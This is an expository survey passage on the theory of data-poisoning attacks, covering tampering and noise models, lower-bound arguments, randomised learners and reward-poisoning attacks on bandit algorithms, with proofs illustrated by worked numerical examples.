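The attacker benefits from seeing each record before deciding whether to replace it. If he had to pick 1,000 positions without seeing the flags, his success probability would again be about 6.7%. A single flag on a record he doesn't control reduces the forecast to zero, and nothing he does later can raise it. The second rule of the online attack is meant to catch records that would cause such a drop.

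An attacker who controls a random share of the data can achieve a success probability of at least μ^(1−p) against every deterministic learner, and can do much better against some. At the bank that needs 5,083 approvals, an attacker with p = 10% raises the expected number of approvals from 5,000 to 5,500, which makes success almost certain.

An attacker's ability to choose which examples to replace also affects the learner's overall error. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that PAC learning in the realizable setting remains possible under p-tampering for every constant p below 1. The untouched examples are still a random sample from the original distribution, and the inserted ones are correctly labelled, so the learner can look for a hypothesis that fits all the examples. An attacker who chooses up to pn examples after seeing them can sometimes make learning impossible, even with correct labels.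 For example, if two hypotheses disagree only on a type of input that makes up less than a share p of the data, the attacker can usually replace every example of that type, so the learner cannot tell which hypothesis is right. Learning remains possible if the attacker has to choose before seeing the examples.

### Several data providers

Often the data come from several organisations, and an attacker may control some of them. In the model of Mahloujifar and colleagues, there are m providers, of which the attacker controls k. The data from each provider he controls must stay close to what it would honestly have sent; for example, a share 1−p of its examples may still be genuine. The providers can have different data distributions, and what one of them sends may depend on what the others have already sent. The attack raises the probability of the bad event from μ to

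μ^(1 − p·k/m).

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together, the model has a 5% chance of failing on a certain patient, and the attacker can tamper with half of the data from four hospitals. Then p·k/m is 0.1 and the chance of failure rises to at least 6.7%. It rises to at least 9.1% if the attacker fully controls the four hospitals, and to at least 22% if the attacker fully controls ten.

The earlier proofs for p-tampering do not cover this case, because they require the attacker to gain control of each example independently. Here, an attacker who controls one example from a hospital is more likely to control the others from it. The argument with ratios still works, since it uses only the probability that the attacker controls each example. If he picks k hospitals at random and can tamper with a share p of their data, this probability is p·k/m for every example. His average success probability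 over the possible choices of hospitals is then at least μ^(1 − p·k/m), so at least one choice achieves this bound. The guarantee therefore applies to an attacker who can choose which hospitals to take over. If he already controls four particular hospitals and cannot choose others, he may gain nothing, because the learner might ignore their data.

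## Averaging arguments: showing that some hard case must exist

The attacks so far make a failure that sometimes happens on clean data common. Another family of proofs works even against learners that never fail on clean data. These proofs allow wrong labels, and they choose a hard learning problem instead of taking the problem as given. One draws the problem at random and shows that any learner's average probability of failure is at least a certain value. Some fixed problem must then be at least as hard for that learner as the average, since the numbers in a list can't all be below their average. This argument, called the probabilistic method, often doesn't identify the hard problem.

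### Two targets and one set of data

In 1985, Valiant extended PAC learning with the malicious-noise model. Each training example is independently clean with probability 1−η; otherwise, the attacker chooses both its input and its label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, give this attacker unlimited computing power and knowledge of the correct labelling rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, but the attack in their best-known proof needs very little of this power or knowledge.

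Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants are salaried and should all be approved. The other 10% are self-employed, and there are two possible target concepts: either all of them should be approved or all should be refused. The learner has to find out which from the data. Whenever the attacker gets a turn, he inserts a self-employed applicant with the wrong decision.

If the attacker supplies one record in 11, a file of 1,100 records contains on average 100 poisoned records and 1,000 clean ones. About 100 of the clean records concern self-employed applicants and show the correct decision. The file therefore has about as many approvals as refusals for the self-employed, whichever decision is correct. The data have exactly the same distribution under both targets, so no learner can distinguish them, however many records it has.

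In general, let the self-employed make up a share ε of the applicants. A record then shows a self-employed applicant with the correct decision with probability (1−η)ε, and with the wrong one with probability η. The two are equal when

η = ε / (1 + ε)

which is about 9.1% for ε = 0.1. An attacker with a higher noise rate can toss a biased coin on each of his turns and sometimes supply an honest record, which brings the effective rate down to this threshold.

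Now suppose a fair coin toss decides the target. The trained model either approves or refuses the self-employed, and the data contain no information about the coin, so with probability 1/2 the model is wrong about them and has error at least ε. Since the average failure probability over the two targets is at least 1/2, the learner fails with probability at least 1/2 on at least one of them.

Kearns and Li use separate streams of positive and negative examples, so their proof has four inputs instead of two, but the calculation is the same. The threshold is also close to the best possible. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that a learner that chooses the hypothesis disagreeing with the fewest training examples can get its error down to about η/(1−η), which is the same threshold solved for the error.

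Learning takes a lot of data when the noise rate is just below the threshold. In *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues proved that the learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension and Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the threshold. For ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.1 percentage points, the first term alone is 100,000.

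### An attacker who chooses what to corrupt

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, introduced a stronger attacker. He sees the whole clean sample, then replaces a fraction of the examples with arbitrary ones. Like the malicious attacker, he knows the target and the distribution, but he also chooses which examples to corrupt. The attacker in the concentration proofs has the same freedom, except that he must use correct labels.

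This freedom roughly doubles the error. If 100 of 1,000 records concern self-employed applicants, a nasty attacker can reverse 50 of the decisions, leaving 50 approvals and 50 refusals. He has changed 5% of the file, but a model that decides wrongly about the self-employed has an error of 10%. A malicious attacker with η = 5% can force an error of only about 5.3%. The nasty attacker can do more damage because each of his changes removes a correct record as well as adding a wrong one.

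Blanc describes the general form of this proof. Two targets disagree on a single input that has probability 2η, and the attacker flips half of its labels, so the data look the same under both targets. Any fixed prediction for that input then has an error of 2η under one of the two targets.

The nasty attacker's extra power does not always make learning impossible where it was possible before. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, showed how to convert any polynomial-time learner that withstands malicious noise on every distribution into one that withstands nasty noise at the same rate η. The conversion turns an error of τ into about τ(1−η) + η. For η = 5%, this raises the best malicious-noise error from 5.3% to 10%, the same error the nasty attacker can force.

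The result differs for learners that only have to work on one known distribution. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then for any factor r there is a class that some polynomial-time learner can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no polynomial-time learner can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r.

### Why the failure probability is often one half

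The two-target argument can't give a failure probability above 1/2 on both targets, because the bound must also cover a learner that ignores the data on the self-employed and tosses a coin.

The attacker may do much better against a particular learner. Suppose the bank follows the majority decision for each type of applicant, the file has 10,000 records, and the attacker controls 10% of them instead of 9.1%. On average, the file then has 1,000 wrong records about the self-employed and 900 correct ones, and the majority decision for them is wrong about 99% of the time. But a learner that knew this attacker's plan could follow the minority instead, so the attack is far from certain to succeed against every learner.

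A failure probability of 1/2 is still enough to refute a PAC guarantee, which must hold for every δ. A learner that fails half the time at every sample size violates it for δ = 40%.

Without an attacker, a developer could deal with such a learner by training several models on separate data and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. Here the held-out examples come from the same poisoned source and contain about as many approvals as refusals for the self-employed, so the developer can't use them to tell which model is right.

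Adding more targets can lower the guaranteed failure probability. Kearns and Li give a second bound for learners that see only positive examples, such as a bank that keeps only the records of approved loans. Of t rare types of applicant, exactly one should be refused, and the attacker inserts approvals for that type until it looks like the others. A noise rate of about ε/(t−1) is enough. However, a learner can approve one of the t types at random and refuse the others, and it then fails only if it approved the one that should be refused, which has probability 1/t. With ε = 10% and t = 11, a noise rate of about 1% therefore forces failure with a probability of only 9.1%. The theorem applies only for δ below 1/t.

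We can get a failure probability close to 1 by accepting a smaller error. We divide the self-employed into 100 trades, each with 0.1% of the applicants, and toss a separate fair coin to set the correct decision for each trade. An attacker with η = 9.1% can hide the results of all 100 tosses by inserting wrong decisions spread evenly over the trades. Any fixed model then decides about half of the trades wrongly, and at least 40 with probability 98%. By averaging over the tosses, some fixed list of correct decisions gives the learner an error of at least 4% with probability at least 98%, compared with an error of 10% with probability 1/2 for a single rare type.

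### Removing the attacker's coins

Some of these attackers toss coins, but against a given learner and target they don't need to. Let s(r) be the success probability when the attacker's coins come up as r, with the data and the learner's seed still random. His overall success probability is the average of s(r), and

E_r[ s(r) ] ≤ max over r of s(r)

so at least one fixed outcome does as well as the mixture. That outcome gives him a fixed plan, which can still react to the data, as long as it specifies in advance what to do for each thing he might see.

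The argument compares attackers with the same information, and it requires the attacker to stay within the budget for every outcome of his coin flips. If the budget only limits him to 10 changed records on average, he could change 20 records half of the time and none otherwise. Fixing the coins to the better of these two outcomes gives an attacker who always changes 20 records, which exceeds the average of 10.

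The best fixed plan may also depend on the learner, whereas above the malicious-noise threshold, the same biased coin lets the attacker make the two targets indistinguishable to every learner.

### The learner's coins and Yao's principle

Randomness can help the learner, because the hard case is chosen after the learner is known but before it makes its random choices. A learner that always approves self-employed applicants is certain to fail if the target refuses them. If it decides by a fair coin toss instead, it fails with probability 1/2 whether the target approves or refuses them.

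A deterministic learner could try to get the same effect from the data, for example by copying the first decision about a self-employed applicant. This works against the malicious attacker at the threshold, since that decision is equally likely to be right or wrong. But a nasty attacker would change that one record, and he cannot influence the result of a coin that the learner tosses later in private.

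Yao's minimax principle, named after the computer scientist Andrew Yao, extends averaging arguments to learners with coins. Let L(r, c) be the probability that the learner with seed r fails in case c, where a case consists of a target, a distribution and an attacker. For any way of drawing r and c independently,

max over c of E_r[ L(r, c) ] ≥ min over r of E_c[ L(r, c) ]

The left side is the randomised learner's failure probability in its worst case. The right side is the failure probability of the best fixed seed on a randomly drawn case. The inequality holds because the average over both r and c lies between the two sides. So to prove a lower bound for all randomised learners, it is enough to find one distribution over cases that is hard for every deterministic learner. For the bank, that distribution picks each of the two targets with probability 1/2.

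In principle, the method can also give the best possible bound. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which Blanc states for finite classes, the best randomised strategy against the worst case and the hardest distribution over cases give the same value. In the example, that value is 1/2, which a learner achieves by tossing a coin.

It matters when the learner tosses its coin. If it does so once during training, the finished model has an error of 0% or 10%, each with probability 1/2. If the model tosses a new coin for every self-employed applicant, its error is 5% under both targets, so it never reaches 10%. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but their ε/(1+ε) bound does not. Blanc shows that the best error for such hypotheses under malicious noise is

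½ · η / (1−η)

plus an amount that shrinks with more data. A learner that wants an error of about 10% can then tolerate a noise rate of up to 16.7% instead of 9.1%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues had earlier achieved 6/7 of the deterministic error with a sample size proportional to the VC dimension, as Blanc recounts.

Under nasty noise, tossing coins to make predictions reduces the best error from 2η to 1.5η for learners that must work on every distribution, and to η for learners that know the input distribution. When no single input has much probability, a deterministic model can get nearly the same improvement by tossing the coins once and storing a separate answer for each input. In the example with 100 trades, such a model would be wrong about roughly half of them.

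### What the hard case may depend on

Kearns and Li's two targets and their distributions depend on ε but not on the learner or the sample size. Only which target the learner fails on can depend on those. For instance, a learner might approve the self-employed when the number of records is even and refuse them when it is odd. The target it fails on then changes with every added record, although it fails on each target at infinitely many sample sizes.

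Other averaging proofs choose a new distribution for each sample size. Suppose n is large and an input has probability 1/n. Even without an attacker, a sample of n examples misses this input about 37% of the time, and the learner then has to guess its label. This gives a hard case for every n, but each case stops being hard if the distribution stays fixed while the sample grows, because the learner almost certainly sees the input. Such a proof shows that no single sample size is enough for all distributions, whereas Kearns and Li's proof shows that no amount of data is enough for their pair.

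Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that Kearns and Li's result relies on wrong labels and on specially chosen distributions, which a real attacker cannot control. To attack an actual bank this way, he would need a group of applicants small enough for his budget, and the bank must have no other way to learn the correct decision for that group. If the bank already knew that the same rule applied to salaried and self-employed applicants, it could learn that rule from the 900 salaried records.

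## When the learner itself is random

A 5% chance of failure can come from the data or from the learner's random seed, and the concentration theorem covers only the first kind. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 past decisions, each an approval or a refusal. Its learner tosses a fair coin for each record and reverses the decision if the coin lands heads. It then approves a new application if at least 5,083 of the resulting decisions are approvals. Each resulting decision is an approval with probability one half, whatever the original decision was, so the learner approves the application with probability 5% on every possible data set.

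The applicant's chance of approval is 5% on every data set, so even rewriting the entire file would not change it. The theorem doesn't apply here because it needs some data sets on which the learner fails and others on which it doesn't, so that the attacker can move from one kind to the other. Putting μ = 5% into it anyway would give the false conclusion that about 276 replacements make an approval 99% certain.

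The learner is immune to poisoning while its seed is private, but not if the seed is public and the applicant sees the coin tosses before he edits the file. He then knows which decisions the learner will reverse, so the learner becomes a deterministic rule that counts approvals. As in the earlier counting example, 199 changes are enough in 99% of cases.

This learner would be useless to a bank because its decisions don't depend on the records. A useful learner must respond to its data, so an attacker can always influence it somewhat. Between 2021 and 2025, three papers worked out how much a seed can limit that influence.

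### Small budgets

Gao and colleagues studied budgets b that grow more slowly than the number of examples n. When the seed is private, their learner trains on only √(n/b) examples, chosen at random. With a million examples and 100 replacements, it trains on 100 examples, each poisoned with probability 1 in 10,000. By the union bound, the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%, so the attack has no effect in at least 99% of training runs. The drawback is that the learner ignores almost all of its data.

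An attacker who sees the seed knows which 100 examples the learner will use, and his budget is just large enough to replace them all. For this case, Gao and colleagues use the vote described earlier, with the data split into about √(bn) separate parts. In the example, that means 10,000 models trained on 100 examples each, so 100 replacements can affect only about 1% of the votes.

The vote needs a random seed only if the attacker can also reorder the file. Moving one record from the end of the file to the front would shift the boundaries of every part. To prevent this, the learner assigns each record to a part by applying a random hash function to the record's content. This works even if the attacker knows the hash function, because replacing one record still affects at most two parts.

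### A fixed share of the data

The same paper shows that a fixed share of poisoned data, however small, defeats every PAC learner for a simple class. The inputs lie on two circles, one directly above the other, and the hypotheses are planes through the point halfway between the circles' centres. An input's label depends only on which circle it lies on.

An attacker with a budget of 1% picks a short arc around the target that contains a third of a percent of all inputs. He flips the labels on this arc and on the diametrically opposite arc of the other circle. The file then looks exactly like clean data from a different, tilted plane. Any learner that is accurate on clean data from every plane must reproduce the flipped labels, so it gets the target wrong.

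A learner that may return hypotheses other than planes could keep the original labels only at the centre of the arc. The attacker prevents this by placing the arc at random, so the target can be anywhere in it. A learner whose error on data from the tilted plane is at most 0.01% can keep the original labels on at most 3% of the arc, so it misclassifies the target with probability at least 97%. The attacker never uses the learner's random seed, so keeping the seed private does not help.

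Hanneke and colleagues nevertheless found a deterministic learner whose error under attack is at most

42 · η · d

in the realizable setting, where d is the VC dimension. It also divides the data and takes a vote, but each part has about 1/(7η) examples, however large the file is. The proof has three steps:

1. An older algorithm, which the learner runs on each part, has an expected error of at most 7ηd with this many examples.
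2. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches six times its mean with probability at most 1/6. The same inequality shows that a sixth or more of the models are wrong about a random target with probability at most 6 · 7ηd, which is 42ηd.
3. The attacker can change at most another sixth of the models. Otherwise, therefore, fewer than a third are wrong and the vote is correct.

The planes have d = 3, so with a budget of 0.1% the error is at most 12.6% on every realizable distribution. This bound is consistent with the attack on the circles because the learner is not a PAC learner. Each part contains about 143 examples even if the file has a billion, so the error on clean data need not approach zero. At this budget, the two flipped arcs contain 0.067% of the inputs, and about nine in ten parts contain no flipped example. The learner resists the attack because each model is trained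 on too few examples to fit such small regions. Choosing the size of the parts also requires knowing the attacker's budget in advance.

In the realizable setting, no learner can do better than this by more than a constant factor, even with a private seed. Suppose there are d−1 rare inputs, each with probability η/2, and fair coins determine their correct labels. Each rare input appears ηn/2 times on average, so at least half of the time it appears no more than ηn times. The attacker can then give all its appearances the same label, which removes all information about the correct one. Any prediction for that input is then wrong with probability one half. Hanneke and colleagues derive an error of at least ηd/32 from this construction, as long as that is below 1%.

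### The poisoned coin

Randomness matters much more in the agnostic setting, where even the best hypothesis makes mistakes. Hanneke and colleagues reduce the problem to a game with a coin. The learner sees n tosses of a coin with an unknown chance of heads and has to predict one more toss. The attacker knows the result of that toss and can change up to ηn of the tosses in the training data.

Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts whichever side came up more often. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so it is usually close to 5,000. If the target toss is heads, the attacker changes heads to tails until tails has the majority. At most 129 changes, or 1.3% of the data, are enough on about 99.5% of data sets. The attack therefore makes this learner wrong almost every time, while a learner that ignored the data would have an error of 50%, the best possible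 on a fair coin.

Every deterministic learner has a coin on which this happens. If the learner predicts heads after seeing only tails, it is always wrong on a coin that always lands tails, even without an attack. The same applies with the sides exchanged. Otherwise, the probability that it predicts heads rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the coin's chance of heads goes from 0 to 1, so for some coin it is exactly one half. On that coin, each prediction has μ = 1/2, and by Talagrand's inequality nearly every data set is close to some data sets that lead to "heads" and to others that lead to "tails". A budget of

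√( n · ln(2n) )

changes gives the attacker the prediction he wants with probability at least 1 − 1/n. For 10,000 tosses, this is 315 changes.

The abstract states a weaker form of the result, that the error is at least twice the best possible. The paper also gives a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best possible error, plus a term of order dη. This bound is useful if the best hypothesis is wrong 1% of the time, but it guarantees nothing if the best hypothesis is wrong almost half the time, as with a fair coin.

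### A random cutoff

A majority vote is vulnerable because changing one toss can flip its prediction from heads to tails. A learner with a seed can instead change its probability of predicting heads gradually. Suppose that probability is 0 if at most 40% of the observed tosses are heads, 1 if at least 60% are, and rises linearly in between. Changing 129 of 10,000 tosses moves the observed share of heads by 1.29 percentage points and the probability of predicting heads by 6.45 points. On a fair coin, the attack raises the error from 50% to about 56%.

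The gradual rule is worse than the majority vote on some clean coins. If the chance of heads is 55%, always predicting heads is wrong 45% of the time, but the gradual rule predicts tails a quarter of the time, so it is wrong 47.5% of the time. This 2.5-point difference is the largest on any clean coin. The table shows error rates for 10,000 tosses and an attacker with 129 changes.

| Chance of heads | Best possible | Majority vote, attacked | Gradual rule, clean | Gradual rule, attacked |
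|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 56.5% |
| 51% | 49% | 86% | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| 55% | 45% | 45% | 47.5% | 54.0% |

The majority vote does better than the gradual rule on the 55% coin, because 129 changes cannot overturn a lead of about 1,000. But its worst excess error is almost 50 points, while the gradual rule's is 9.

The best width for the gradual range depends on the budget. If the range extends a distance w on either side of one half, the excess error on clean coins is at most w/4, and the attack adds at most η/(2w). Apart from small effects of sampling, the total is smallest at w = √(2η), where it equals

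√( η/2 ).

For a budget of 1.29%, this is about 8 points. With a million tosses of a fair coin, changing 1,290 of them (0.129%) still makes the majority vote wrong 99.5% of the time, but the best gradual rule has an excess error of at most 2.5 points.

### From the coin to general classes

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the square root also applies to general hypothesis classes, where the optimal excess error for randomised learners is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. Cutting the budget to a quarter therefore cuts the excess error to about half, whereas in the realizable setting it cuts the error to about a quarter.

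Their learner uses exponential weights. From a finite list of m hypotheses, it picks each hypothesis h with a probability proportional to

exp( −t · L(h) )

where L(h) is the share of training examples that h gets wrong. If t is 0, the learner ignores the data, and if t is very large, it nearly always picks the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. (The same rule is a standard tool in differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect an output.)

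An attacker with budget η can change each L(h) by at most η. Each weight changes by a factor of at most e^(tη), and each probability by a factor of at most e^(2tη), because the sum of the weights changes too. The attack can therefore change the probability of any prediction by at most 4tη. Picking at random instead of taking the best hypothesis increases training error by at most ln(m)/t. With t = √( ln(m)/η ), both terms are of order √( η · ln m ).

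The coin problem has two hypotheses, "always heads" and "always tails". For a budget of 1.29%, this formula gives t of about 7.3. With that t, the learner's error is about 55% on the attacked fair coin, and its excess error on clean coins is up to 3.8 percentage points.

Most classes contain infinitely many hypotheses, so the learner first has to make a finite list. It draws about √( d/(4η) ) examples at random from the first half of the data and keeps one hypothesis for each way in which the class can label them. For d = 3 and a budget of 0.01%, this is 86 examples. The class can label them in at most about 470,000 ways, rather than 2⁸⁶, because its VC dimension limits the number of labellings. The chance that any of the 86 is poisoned is below 2%. The learner then applies exponential weights to this list, using the second half of the data.

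The constants in the theorem are too large for practical use. The upper bound on the excess error is

36 · √(ηd) · ln( e/(ηd) )

which is below 100% only if ηd is less than about four in a million. The lower bound is √(dη)/36, or about 0.3 points for a coin and a budget of 1%. The theorem settles how the error grows with the budget and the VC dimension, but gives little information about its actual size.

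### Why a public seed need not cost anything

Before turning to exponential weights, Chornomaz and colleagues discuss a simpler learner for the coin, which takes a majority vote over a random subsample of about 1/η tosses. For a budget of η = 1.29%, that is about 77 tosses, of which the attacker has changed one on average. If the attacker can't see the random seed, the learner's error on a fair coin is about 59%. An attacker who sees the seed knows which 77 tosses count, and can make the learner wrong every time by changing at most 39 of them.

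Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any learner with a private seed can be converted into one with a public seed whose expected error is no higher. This holds even though a learner is deterministic once the attacker knows its seed, and every deterministic learner has a coin on which its error is close to 100%.

The conversion changes only how the learner uses its randomness. For a data set S and an input x, let A(S, x) be the probability, over the original learner's seeds, that it predicts 1. The new learner draws a single number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and predicts 1 whenever r ≤ A(S, x). It makes each prediction with the same probability as before, but the threshold r is now the same for all data sets.

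Suppose the correct label is 0, so the attacker wants the prediction 1. Among all the data sets he can produce, one has the highest value of A. If any of them leads to the prediction 1 for a given r, then this one does too. He can therefore use it for every r, and seeing r first gains him nothing. The same argument works for the label 1 and the lowest value of A. In general, the attacker does at least as well if he can choose the poison S′ separately for each seed, but for the converted learner the two sides are equal:

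max over S′ of E_r[ loss ] = E_r[ max over S′ of loss ]

For the bank that reverses decisions by coin toss, A is 5% on every data set. The converted learner ignores the records and approves the applicant if r is at most 0.05. An applicant who sees r learns whether he will get the loan but can't change the outcome.

The gradual rule for the coin shows why it does no harm that every seed has a bad coin. With a shared threshold, the learner draws a random cutoff between 40% and 60% and predicts heads if the observed share of heads is at least that large. If the cutoff is 47%, the bad coin has a 47% chance of heads. But the coin is fixed before the learner draws its cutoff. On a fair coin, 129 changes can move the observed share across the cutoff for only about 12.9% of seeds. The attacker always wins on those seeds and wins half the time on the others, so the error is again about 56%.

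The threshold must be shared to protect against an attacker who sees the learner's randomness. If the learner instead drew a separate random number for every possible count of heads, an attacker without the seed would do no better than before, but one who saw the numbers could search the roughly 259 counts within his reach and would almost certainly find one that leads to the prediction he wants.

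The theorem also requires that the target not depend on the seed. Suppose the data contain many coins, with chances of heads spread between 40% and 60%. An attacker who sees the cutoff before choosing a target can pick a coin whose chance of heads is close to it, and control that coin's prediction almost every time. The guarantee is for a target drawn at random, so it does not cover this attacker.

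Converting the learner can also make its errors occur together. Suppose the original learner wrongly approves each of 100 types of applicant independently with probability 5%. Its models typically make about five such errors, and practically never more than 50. After the conversion, 5% of seeds produce a model that wrongly approves all 100 types, and the rest produce one that approves none. The expected error is the same, but the probability of a very bad model rises from almost zero to 5%. The converted model may also lie outside the hypothesis class, for example if every hypothesis in the class approves exactly five types.

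### Why no learner can avoid the square root

The lower bound starts from a learner's probability F(p) of predicting heads after training on clean tosses of a coin with chance p of heads. If the target toss is heads, the attacker changes some heads to tails so that the data look like clean tosses of a coin with chance p − η. If it is tails, he makes them look like tosses of a coin with chance p + η. This takes about ηn changes on average, and slightly more on some data sets. The resulting excess error is at least

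½ · ( F(p + η) − F(p − η) ).

The attacker therefore does the most damage where F is steep. A learner could keep F flat everywhere, but then it would often predict the less likely side of a clearly biased coin.

With a budget of 1%, every learner has an excess error of at least 3.3 points on some coin. If the learner predicts the less likely side of the 40% coin or the 60% coin with probability at least one sixth, its excess error on that coin is at least 3.3 points without any attack. Otherwise, F rises by at least two thirds between 40% and 60%. If we divide this interval into ten steps of two percentage points, F rises by at least 6.7 points on one of them, and an attack at the middle of that step causes an excess error of at least 3.3 points. The best gradual rule has an excess error of at most 7.1 points, so it is within about a factor of two of the optimum.

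For a class of VC dimension d, some d inputs behave like separate coins. An attacker who uses his whole budget on the target coin can change about a dη fraction of its tosses, which suggests an excess error of order √(dη).

This argument has a gap, because the learner might use the other coins to estimate the target coin's chance of heads. If the attacker gave all the coins the same chance, for example, the learner could combine all n tosses. Chornomaz and colleagues close the gap by drawing each coin's chance of heads independently from a fixed distribution near one half, so the other coins carry no information about the target. For every learner, the average excess error over these draws is of order √(dη), so at least one choice of chances gives an excess error at least as large as that average.

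### One distribution for infinitely many sample sizes

Since the worst choice of chances may depend on the sample size, the excess error could still eventually become small on every fixed distribution.

Chornomaz and colleagues rule this out. Their hard distribution for a single coin uses a finite set of chances of heads that does not depend on the sample size n. If the attacker can shift the apparent chance by one percentage point, eleven values between 41% and 59% are enough. With d coins and a budget scaled accordingly, there are 11^d combinations. For every sufficiently large n, at least one of these combinations is hard for the learner. Since there are finitely many combinations but infinitely many sample sizes, some combination must be hard for infinitely many sample sizes.

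The learner may do well on that distribution at other sample sizes, perhaps at most of them. The hard combination can also differ between learners. But whether the seed is private or public, a developer cannot rely on the excess error falling below order √(dη) and staying there as the data grow.

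## Proofs for one named algorithm: the example of bandit learners

A multi-armed bandit learner repeatedly chooses among K options, called arms. It sees a random reward only for the arm it has just chosen, so it gathers its own training data. Suppose a news site shows each visitor one of two articles and records the reading time. Readers spend an average of four minutes on article A and three on article B, but the learner does not know this. A good learner soon shows A almost every time. Its regret, the reading time it loses compared with always showing A, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T.

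Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who wants the learner to choose an inferior target arm, here B. In each round he sees the learner's choice and the true reward, and he can change the reward before the learner receives it. His cost is the total size of his changes. He doesn't know the arms' true averages, but he knows which of two algorithms the learner runs:

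- ε-greedy picks a random arm with a small probability ε_t in round t, and otherwise the arm with the highest average reward so far.
- UCB (upper confidence bound) uses no random numbers. It picks the arm with the highest value of average + 3σ√(ln t / N), where N counts how often it has chosen that arm and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The bonus makes it return to arms that it has rarely tried.

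The attacker knows the algorithm, so he can compute each change from a formula. The proof that his attack works follows a pattern common throughout the field. It defines a good event, shows that this event has probability at least 1−δ, and then deduces, with no further use of probability, that the attack works whenever the event occurs.

### A band that holds at all times

The good event is that, for every arm and every number of pulls N, the average of the arm's true rewards lies within β(N) of its long-run mean, where

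β(N) = √( (2σ²/N) · ln( π²KN² / (3δ) ) ).

Jun and colleagues assume sub-Gaussian noise, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For one arm and one value of N, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

Pr[ |average − mean| ≥ β(N) ] ≤ 2·exp( −N·β(N)² / (2σ²) ) = 6δ / (π²KN²).

The sum of 1/N² over all N is π²/6, so these probabilities add up to δ/K for each arm. By the union bound, the chance that any average ever leaves its band is at most δ.

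The proof needs a confidence band for every number of pulls N because that number depends on the rewards. A learner tends to drop an arm after a run of low rewards, so an arm's average at a given round is not the average of a sample whose size was fixed in advance.

### Why the attack works on the good event

Against ε-greedy, the attacker acts only when the learner picks A. He lowers the reward just enough to put A's average at least 2β(N) below B's, where N is the number of times the learner has chosen B. On the good event, B's average is now at most β(N) above its long-run mean and will never be more than β(N) below it, because the band narrows as N grows. Any later fall in B's average is therefore less than 2β(N). A's average stays the same until the learner next picks A, so B stays ahead, and the learner picks B whenever it doesn't explore.

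UCB could still return to A because of the bonus, so the attacker adds a margin Δ₀ to the distance. The learner then goes back to A only if A's bonus exceeds Δ₀, which requires

N < 9σ² · ln t / Δ₀²

where N now counts the pulls of A. The number of times the learner picks A therefore grows only logarithmically. This also keeps the attack cheap, since the attacker has few rewards to change. If he raised B's rewards instead, he would have to keep doing so in nearly every round.

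### The two theorems

Let Δᵢ be the amount by which arm i's mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't. For UCB with T ≥ 2K and δ ≤ 1/2, set

M = 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) · ln T.

With probability at least 1−δ, the learner chooses the target in at least T − (K−1)·M rounds, and the attacker's total cost is at most

M · Σ(Δᵢ + Δ₀) + σ(K−1) · √( 32·M · ln( π²KM² / (3δ) ) )

where the sum runs over the other K−1 arms. For the news site, take a million visitors, a noise level and margin of one minute each, and δ = 5%. The site then shows B at least 999,874 times, and the attacker removes at most 495 minutes of recorded reading time in total.

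For ε-greedy, let s be the sum of the exploration probabilities ε_t up to round T, and suppose that δ ≤ 1/2 and s ≥ K·ln(K/δ)/(e−2). With probability at least 1−2δ, the learner chooses the target in at least

n = T − s − √( 3s · ln(K/δ) )

rounds. With m = s/K + √( 3(s/K) · ln(K/δ) ), the cost is below

m · ΣΔᵢ + (K−1) · m · ( β(m) + 3β(n) ).

If ε_t = 1/t, the site shows B at least 999,973 times in a million with probability at least 90%, and the attack uses about 35 minutes.

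The allowed failure probability doubles from δ to 2δ for ε-greedy because the algorithm explores at random. One δ covers the rewards, and the other covers the chance that exploration picks A unusually often. The attacker doesn't need to predict the random choices, since he sees each one before he acts. The UCB guarantee holds for all T at once because the good event does. But the ε-greedy proof bounds how often exploration picks A for one value of T at a time, so its probability of 1−2δ applies to each T separately.

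In simulations with two arms, UCB chose the inferior arm in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, and in 156 rounds without an attack. The theorems give only lower bounds on the success probability, because an attack can succeed even when some average leaves its band.

### Why more confidence costs little

With two arms, σ = 1, 100 pulls and δ = 5%, the band extends 0.53 on either side. A band for one arm at a single time would extend about 0.27, so covering both arms and all times roughly doubles the width. Making δ a hundred times smaller widens the band only to 0.61. The cost bound for the UCB attack on the news site also rises slowly as δ shrinks, and the guaranteed number of rounds in which the learner chooses B doesn't change.

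| Failure allowance δ | Band after 100 pulls | Cost bound, UCB, one million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.53 | 495 |
| 0.05% | 0.61 | 531 |
| one in a billion | 0.80 | 614 |

This is because δ appears only inside a logarithm, which comes from the assumption about the tails of the noise. If we knew only that the noise has variance 1, Chebyshev's inequality would give a band of 0.45 for a single average at δ = 5% and 4.5 at δ = 0.05%.

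An error in σ matters much more than the choice of δ. With normal noise and σ = 1, the chance that an arm's average lies outside the 0.53 band after 100 pulls is about one in nine million. If the true σ is 2, that chance rises to about 0.8%. The δ in the theorem does not include the chance that the attacker has misjudged σ.

### Poisoning a log before the learner reads it

Many sites collect rewards during the day and update the learner at night. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, let the attacker edit the rewards in such a log. He looks for the edits with the smallest sum of squares that satisfy

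Pr[ the next arm is the target ] ≥ 1 − δ.

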